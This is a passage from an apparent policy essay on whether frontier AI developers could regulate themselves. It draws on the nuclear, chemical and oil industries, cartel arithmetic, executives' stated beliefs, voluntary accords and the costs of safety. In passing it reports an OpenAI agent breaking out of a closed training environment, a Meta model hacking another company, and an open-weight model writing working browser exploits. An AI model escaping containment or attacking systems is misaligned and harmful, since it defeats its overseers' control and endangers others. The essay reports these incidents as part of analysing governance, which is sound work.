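Flying has become much safer. The spill commission reports that the United States had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, although there were ten to twenty times as many flights. The risk per flight therefore fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 60. But the joint team didn't exist yet, and over the same decades jets replaced propeller aircraft and navigation improved. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) credits shared data and collaboration with much of the progress. They may well have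 helped, but the long decline began before either scheme.

Cooperation with the regulator also has a risk. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve technical data on its behalf, which the spill commission praised as a way to share experts. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

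### What oil drillers could copy

The chemical and nuclear schemes both followed accidents that damaged a whole industry's reputation, so that damage can't explain why INPO became so much stronger than the chemical scheme. The table compares other features that might explain the difference. It also covers the position of offshore oil companies after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 workers.

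| Feature | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms | Offshore oil companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities in 2010 | About 180 association members, with many more firms outside | A few giants and many smaller independents |
| Price competition when the scheme began | Little, as most utilities were local monopolies | Strong | Strong |
| Inspection by peers | Every site, about every two years | Optional reviews from the mid-1990s | None like INPO's |
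| Cost of leaving | Possible loss of insurance | Small | No scheme to leave |
| Regulator behind the scheme | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforced the law, not the code | The government controls the drilling leases |

Weak price competition helped, because a utility with a local monopoly could usually pass its safety costs on to customers and lost nothing by teaching its methods to a utility in another state. But INPO has survived in places where utilities now compete, so weak competition may matter more for starting such a scheme than for keeping it going.

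The spill commission thought oil companies had the money and the motive to copy INPO, since a single blowout had hurt all of them. The government could also make membership a condition of drilling on public seabed. But nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, whereas drillers keep moving to new locations with new equipment, so oil companies might hide proprietary technology from a rival's inspectors. They also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims. The oil industry was more fragmented too, although the commission, citing Rees, noted that nuclear operators had also been fragmented until Three Mile Island.

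Insurance would probably have given an oil institute less power. A company as large as BP can cover its own losses, so it doesn't need an insurer's approval. Federal law also capped an offshore operator's liability for most damages at $75 million, apart from the cost of removing the oil.

The commission was firmest about who should run the institute, and it ruled out the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, because it lobbied for oil companies and had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. INPO does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power. The association set up a Center for Offshore Safety anyway, and the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* later repeated the call for an independent body with no advocacy role.

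Independence would not remove the need for a regulator. Power companies also produce coal ash, and when political opposition blocked regulation of it, they relied on a voluntary plan from their own industry group and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam at a Tennessee Valley Authority power station failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority also runs nuclear plants and belongs to INPO. Coal ash is less frightening than a reactor, which may explain some of the difference in care, but the Authority also worked under very different oversight for each.

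*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI, because developers have expertise and resources that governments can use. Two of its recommendations are for national regulators and five are for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023.

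They chose industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety. Such cases can show how a good scheme runs but not how often schemes fail, so the chemical and oil cases matter as well. AI developers could organise their own inspections and even a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, but they could not create a government agency with the power to stop a model.

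## A small number of firms

The United States had 26 nuclear utilities in 2010, and the chemical association had about 180 members. Frontier AI has fewer firms than either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten firms in the United States alone. Both papers concern government rules, but a small number should also help firms that try to govern themselves, because each firm keeps more of the benefit of its own care and has more to lose if a joint agreement collapses.

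### What a firm gets back from acting alone

By Olson's arithmetic, if a measure costs a firm 1 and brings the industry 10, each of five equal firms would gain by taking it alone, because its share of the benefit is 2. With twenty equal firms, each firm's share is 0.5, so none would gain by taking it alone.

Real firms are unequal, so a firm's share of the benefit matters more than the number of firms. With these numbers, any firm that receives more than a tenth of the benefit will act even if no other firm does. An industry of two large firms and fifty small ones can therefore do better than one of twenty equal firms, even though the small firms contribute nothing.

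The nuclear industry shows that self-regulation can last without a small number of firms. Each of 26 equal utilities would have got back only 0.38 of the 10, yet INPO survived, probably because a utility that left could lose its insurance. Having few firms isn't enough to ensure public safety either, because the 10 counts only the industry's gains. A monopolist would receive all 10 and still have no reason to prevent harm to strangers that doesn't hurt the company.

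### What a firm loses by cheating

When a measure is too expensive for any firm to take alone, the firms need an agreement that each would rather keep than break. The standard economic model of a cartel shows how the number of firms affects that choice.

Suppose n firms agree to some restraint, such as longer testing before release, and split a total profit P equally each period, so each earns P/n. A firm that breaks the pact takes all the customers and earns P for one period. Its rivals then notice, everyone competes without restraint, and profits fall to zero for good. Whether a firm keeps the pact depends on the discount factor d, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. If d is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents.

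Keeping the pact is worth P/n + dP/n + d²P/n + …, which adds up to P/(n(1 − d)). Cheating is worth P. Keeping the pact is therefore at least as good when d is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three firms and 0.9 for ten. A firm in a larger group needs more patience because its own share of the profit is smaller and cheating gains it all the other firms' shares.

Two features of AI make the pact harder to keep. The first is that rivals may take a long time to notice cheating. If they take k periods, the cheater earns P in each one, and the threshold rises to the k-th root of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.90 for three firms and four periods.

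The other is that the game may end. Suppose that in each period one firm wins permanently with probability q, for instance because its lead becomes too large to close. The pact then yields future profits only if no firm has won yet, so each firm behaves as if its discount factor were d(1 − q).

The table combines these. Its last column assumes that firms value a dollar next year at 91 cents, that each period lasts one quarter, and that cheating goes unnoticed for four quarters. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real company.

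| Equal firms | Discount factor needed if rivals notice after one period | Needed if they notice after four | Highest yearly chance of a final winner that the pact survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Fails even at zero |

Ordinary impatience doesn't threaten a pact among three firms, even if cheating stays hidden for a year, but the prospect of one firm winning for good does. Frontier developers are trying to automate much of AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, and the first to succeed might pull away from the rest. Nobody knows how likely this is. On these assumptions, someone who puts the chance at 5 percent a year should expect a pact of six firms to be possible, and someone who puts it at 30 percent should doubt even a pact of three.

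The model leaves out the winner's prize. If cheating makes a firm more likely to win, the temptation is stronger than in the table. But a real cheater rarely takes every customer, and a nuclear utility with a local monopoly couldn't take any. AI developers are closer to the model, since many of their customers can switch easily. For example, OpenRouter, a popular marketplace, lets software developers use AI models from many companies through a single interface.

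### How many developers are near the front

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines scores on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's best model led with 65, and the median for comparable models was 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, according to a Google slide posted by the programmer Simon Willison. Outside these three companies, the best model whose weights anyone can download came from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and scored 46. The next best, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 33 and 32 in the index's open-weight comparison, *开放权重模型比较*.

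The index seems to have three leaders and a long tail, but the rankings have changed several times in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that one or two labs at a time led the index for most of the period since late 2022. Between early June and mid-July, the number of labs scoring above 50 on an earlier version rose from two to six. The six were Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot (57), SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (54), Z.ai (51) and Meta (51). Google wasn't among them, and in early September its best model was in tenth place (Fortune, 2026). In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top five places, with Google next at 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google gained 11 points within a month.

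Few labs would need to join a pact at any given time, but it is hard to predict a few months ahead which ones. A pact signed in early June by the two labs then above 50 would have covered a third of the labs above 50 by mid-July.

Computing power is a steadier measure. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much the five largest American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. By these estimates, none of the five had as much as a third of their combined total.

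Revenue is more concentrated. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic's annual rate at $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese labs, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last estimated. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* later estimated that China's six leading AI firms together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

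Revenue is a crude measure of a firm's share of the industry's benefit, but it illustrates Olson's condition. If a measure cost 1 and benefited the industry by 10, Anthropic would get back about 3 and OpenAI about 2, so either would pay for it alone. A developer earning $1 billion would get back 0.05 and would leave it to them. Google's and Meta's shares are harder to estimate because their AI earnings are mixed up with much larger businesses. If the measure cost 4, no firm would take it alone. A single firm is therefore more likely to take cheap measures, such as publishing test results, than expensive ones, such as holding back a finished model.

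### The followers

Free-riding by small developers matters because they aren't far behind the leading firms. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model, one that customers can use but not download, first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Moonshot's lag was 64 days when it released the weights a month earlier, but the measured lag grows by a day each day until the next release.

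The measured lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt the Intelligence Index in October so that most of the score came from private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. Followers may be tuning their models to public tests, or public questions may have leaked into their training data. Either way, three months probably understates the lag in general ability.

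For hacking, where an early warning would be most useful, the lag is also longer than three months. Barry measured it in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months in AISI's previous tests. The American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models, though probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

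This matters because a model that can write working attacks on a widely used browser is dangerous whether it ranks first or twentieth. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. When a dangerous capability first appears, a handful of firms can produce it, and a pact among them could in principle contain it. Half a year later more firms can produce it, including companies that publish their weights, which nobody can withdraw.

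The lag also limits how long the leaders could hold back together. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused and Moonshot kept its present pace, it would reach today's best public score in roughly three months on Raschka's measure, or perhaps eight to ten if private tests are the better guide. These estimates are probably too short, because followers that train on the leaders' answers, a practice called distillation, would slow down too. Raschka also mentions the possibility that the leaders have better models they have not released, in which case their real lead is longer than the public one.

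Firms behind the leaders have committed to less, and rules made for the leaders don't always cover them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models for hacking risk reportedly excludes open models.

Belfield's case for a small group rests on scarce computing power, which might keep newcomers out. He pointed out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the items on nuclear export lists have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. He assumed that progress would keep depending on ever larger training runs, and said that his scenarios would be much less relevant if better algorithms or distributed training ended that dependence.

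The evidence since then is mixed. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but Moonshot still came within three months of the best public model on one measure. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though they may capture a much larger share within a few years.

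### A cartel, or a harder race

Economists use the same repeated-game arithmetic to explain price-fixing, so the pact need not be about safety. Developers who agreed to delay their models would also be agreeing to supply less, at their customers' expense. Those customers have benefited a lot from competition. After the four launches in eight days in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's leading model and cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cost $0.31. A pact that delayed launches like these would need to prevent a good deal of harm to be worthwhile, and outsiders would have trouble telling a safety delay from a commercial one.

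Rival developers also supply one another with computing power. Anthropic rents it from Google and Amazon, and both Anthropic and Google rent it from SpaceX. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A supplier could in theory refuse capacity to a developer that broke a safety pact, which would be a stronger penalty than any chemical firm faced. But it could also refuse capacity to hurt a competitor.

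Having few firms can also intensify competition. One firm's launch changes little for the others in an industry of fifty, but in an industry of five it immediately shifts customers and rankings. Every firm can also believe it might win. When Google's flagship model, due in June 2026, had still not appeared in September, Meta's chief AI officer publicly mocked the company with the words "gemini who?". A firm that falls behind gets this treatment whatever its reason for the delay. Rivals who watch one another this closely could also police an agreement, but they mostly see launches and scores, not which tests a competitor skipped.

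In 2026, the frontier AI market looked much more like a race than a cartel, with prices falling and the lead changing hands several times. Having few firms has not been enough to produce restraint. A pact may still be possible, since no developer has yet seriously tried one with penalties.

The condition is partly met. The three to six leading firms are few enough for a pact to be feasible, and two of them earn enough to pay for cheap measures on their own. But their followers are too close behind for the leaders to contain a danger for long. The condition would count as met if followers stayed more than a year behind on private tests through several releases, or if the top labs' share of the world's computing power rose so steeply that followers could not keep up. It would count as unmet if open-weight models came within a few weeks of the best closed models on hacking or biology, or if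 companies like Meituan began to reach the frontier.

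## Shared beliefs about risk

A pact among developers also depends on how dangerous each thinks its models are. Suppose each month of safety testing costs a developer $200 million and halves the remaining chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion. A developer that puts the initial chance at 10 percent expects to lose $2 billion without testing. The first month of testing would reduce that expected loss by $1 billion, the second by $500 million and the third by $250 million. A fourth would reduce it by only $125 million, less than the month costs, so the developer would test for three months. A developer that puts the initial chance at 1 percent would reduce its expected loss by only $100 million with the first month, so it wouldn't test at all. If the pact required one month of testing, the first developer would think that too short and the second would think it too long.

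Firms don't need identical beliefs, though. Suppose there are five developers, and an accident at any one would cost each of them $20 billion. The sceptic now gains from its rivals' testing as well as its own. If it puts the chance of an accident at 1 percent for each firm, a month of testing by all five cuts its expected losses by $500 million and costs it $200 million, so it should sign the pact. If it puts the chance at 0.3 percent, testing cuts its expected losses by only $150 million, and it should refuse. In this example, a pact can work when firms' estimates of the danger differ tenfold but not when they differ thirtyfold.

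Ostrom listed common understanding among the features that help people govern a shared resource. It means that users have roughly the same picture of how the resource works and how their actions affect one another. Fishermen who disagree about whether fish are scarce can learn something from their next few catches. AI developers disagree partly about events that have not happened, so they learn from experience more slowly.

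Nuclear operators came to share a view of the danger, and Rees traces much of it to the US Navy. Many INPO staff, including its first two presidents, were veterans of the Navy's reactor programme. Before Three Mile Island, many utility executives had run reactors much as they ran coal plants. INPO therefore both relied on a common view of the danger and spread it, which suggests that a scheme can start before every firm agrees about the risk.

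The heads of several AI companies have a common history too. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei worked there before he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. As Yank-Jacobs (2026) recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Altman and Amodei spent the 2010s worrying in public about runaway AI, while Zuckerberg has no such record. Despite their common background, Musk and Amodei both left OpenAI and now run rivals to it.

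### What the companies' leaders believe

In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that models already posed real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from models acting on their own "may not be far behind". In September he called for the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

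In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule.

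The two companies hold similar views, but Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast AI develops, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how far it develops. A developer could obey a speed limit for years and eventually reach a level that OpenAI's proposal would forbid.

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said on December 4, 2026, that there were "real and serious risks" and that researchers needed time to get the science right, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). He also wanted ten times as many people and resources for safety and security research. Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, and Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's September call, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

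Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagrees with all of them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), an August report on his essay about AI, quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk that others raise. The essay warned that any policy delaying American releases, even by a month, could let foreign models get ahead. In September he wrote that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and that liability gave companies a strong reason to prevent harm (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)).

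This disagreement is harder to resolve than one over whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 10 percent. A developer with a low estimate may still accept a short delay if its rivals do the same. Zuckerberg considers delay itself a danger because he thinks it would help China, so a longer delay would make a rule that bound only American firms look worse to him.

Microsoft's leaders focus on keeping models obedient. In late 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's superintelligence team, set the goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that works in the service of people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing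 a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. The rules cover model behavior and do not limit how fast a company builds new models.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers and would lose sales in a slowdown. Like Meta, it opposes a federal body to oversee frontier AI.

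Less is on record about what the main Chinese developers believe. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments that covered testing and transparency. Neither set addresses the pace of development. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, from September 2026, reports that China called the American push a "Cold War tactic", but that doesn't show what engineers at Moonshot or DeepSeek think about losing control of a model.

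### Who has joined what

If companies share beliefs about risk, they are likely to join the same agreements. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, none of them Chinese.

In late September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

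The Dumfries House Principles followed on December 4. They came out of a private meeting King Charles held with AI leaders at a Scottish estate in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted them in confidential talks. The participants Ditchley named came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as government, universities and charities (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

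Constantin says the ten principles include making AI benefit people and nature, being careful at the frontier, and keeping humans responsible for the most consequential decisions. Ditchley's guidelines also acknowledge "potential existential risks", and Ditchley says the guidelines don't set out a system of regulation.

It isn't clear whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. But Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles carry no list of signatories. The table therefore counts participants.

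| Company | Frontier Model Forum by 2024 | Safety framework by end of 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Named participant in Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
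| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear in every column. The White House accord brought in Meta and SpaceXAI, but Yank-Jacobs, citing CNN, says that Zuckerberg wrote the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The leaders who want a slowdown and the leader who opposes one could all accept those terms. Their signatures show that companies with different beliefs can agree on audits, but not that they agree about the danger.

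### Safety practice and stated belief

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade the safety practices of seven developers in summer 2025 and eight that winter. In the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba got a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The summer edition found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

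SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and rated none of them better than weak. Both groups relied largely on published documents, so they would underrate a company that worked carefully but wrote little about it. They agree on the top two and on xAI's weakness but disagree on whether Meta ranks above Google DeepMind, so differences in the middle of these rankings probably mean little.

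A leader's fear of AI doesn't seem to guarantee careful practice in his own company. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, yet xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and didn't publish one until the following month. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible".

The evidence on Meta is also mixed. Days after a Meta model hacked another company, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). But he also says that Meta held back its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe, and he contrasts this with rivals who wanted everyone to act together: "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would."

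OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed training environment, Constantin reports, citing the company's statement. The company also put off going public this year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, though the company was still ahead in November. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

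Some employees don't share their leaders' confidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

### Beliefs as marketing

Companies can benefit commercially from warning about danger. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that the calls for a slowdown reflect companies' commercial needs, since an expensive race to build the biggest model may not be the best way to sell their products. A slowdown would also protect whichever companies are ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published after Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all proposed regulation in the summer of 2026, reports critics' fear that safety rules would entrench the largest companies. Those companies already have the lawyers and security teams needed for certification,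 and startups don't. The same suspicion applies to Meta, whose plan to put AI in everybody's hands is also its plan to win customers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called Zuckerberg's essay "self-serving".

Commercial position doesn't fully explain these leaders' views. Musk endorsed the slowdown although a freeze would have favoured Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were ahead of his company's. Google had also fallen behind by September, but Hassabis still wants more time. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed.

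Amodei openly uses safety to recruit. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, marketing can spread good conduct even if nobody is sincere. But this works for practices that cost little and attract staff and customers. A company that only pretends to fear its models will probably stop pretending when restraint becomes expensive, so a promise to hold back a finished model depends on real belief much more than a promise to publish test results does.

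### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on the danger

The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles while disagreeing about almost everything else, so perhaps developers need only overlapping interests. Amodei also makes the missile comparison, and he ranks possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing before release and then a limit on how fast models can improve themselves. Companies could probably reach agreements in the same order. Meta's February 2025 safety framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic and OpenAI also worry about, but not loss of control.

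Security against theft looks even easier to agree on, because every developer that sells access to a secret model loses if somebody steals it. But a pact adds little, since each firm already has that reason to protect its own model. A rule against theft also has no effect on models that anyone can download. Moonshot publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its strongest models, and Meta said in August that it would publish the weights of some of its own.

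Zuckerberg and Amodei partly agree even on the hardest subject, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Zuckerberg says companies should spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards it. Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. They give different reasons, and Zuckerberg leaves the decision to each company, but both think that race should be avoided.

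The objection holds for narrow rules but not for expensive ones, because a developer has to believe in the danger to accept a long delay. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that coordination fails if one party doesn't comply, and Meta reached the frontier in October with no intention of slowing down. Before then, the other developers could have coordinated without Meta.

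The condition is partly met. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI now describe the danger in similar terms, and most developers accept the need for safeguards against biological weapons and hacking. Meta rejects a coordinated slowdown, and the Chinese companies' views on loss of control are largely unknown. The condition would be met if Meta and at least one leading Chinese developer accepted a common numerical limit on self-improving AI. It would be unmet if the companies that now call for a slowdown failed to agree on a first limit, or dropped the idea once a limit delayed one of their models.

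## What safety costs compared with what the race pays

A developer that fears its own models still has to spend money to act on that fear. Firms tend to keep rules they wrote themselves when following them is inexpensive or profitable, and to drop them when they would lose market position. Chemical companies in Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, which cost them money, but they cut pollution no faster than other firms. Most nuclear utilities had a local monopoly when INPO began, so they could charge their customers for safety, but AI developers have no such monopoly.

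### What each kind of safety costs

Extra staff are the least expensive part of safety. In November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If each cost the company $2 million a year, 100 would cost $200 million, or about one day's revenue, based on the $16.8 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The larger loss is the research those people would otherwise have done, since several of them are senior leaders.

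The main burden of safety testing is the time it takes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. But one person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests can quickly find dangers that people have already thought of, but they may miss others.

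Safeguards also use computing power. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that an early version raised the computing power needed to serve customers by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. Later versions used less computing power. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its safety framework, says its safeguards to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons came at "reasonable costs".

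Safety research competes with model development for chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

Some safeguards make a model less capable. In October 2026 Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The model lost little capability but also became only slightly safer, because it could still do most of what the test measured.

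Safety measures hurt a developer most by delaying its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improve. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

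A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter. If that growth rate continued and a delay pushed the whole curve back by six weeks, revenue at any moment would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. At the third quarter's level, that is $2.7 billion a quarter, more than the company's adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion. On the same assumptions, a six-month delay would cut revenue by about half. The real loss is probably smaller, because existing models keep selling and chips idled by the delay can serve customers. It could be larger if a rival took the lead and customers moved to it permanently.

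### What the race pays

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts OpenAI's valuation at around $852 billion. These valuations make sense only if investors expect profits far above today's.

Cash does not limit Anthropic's spending on safety. By Mowshowitz's account, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it can easily afford more safety staff. But it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so it can't afford to stop growing. Mowshowitz also reads the company's stock-market filing as a statement to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

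Many people outside the companies would lose from a slowdown too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and when μ is small, the choice of safety level does.

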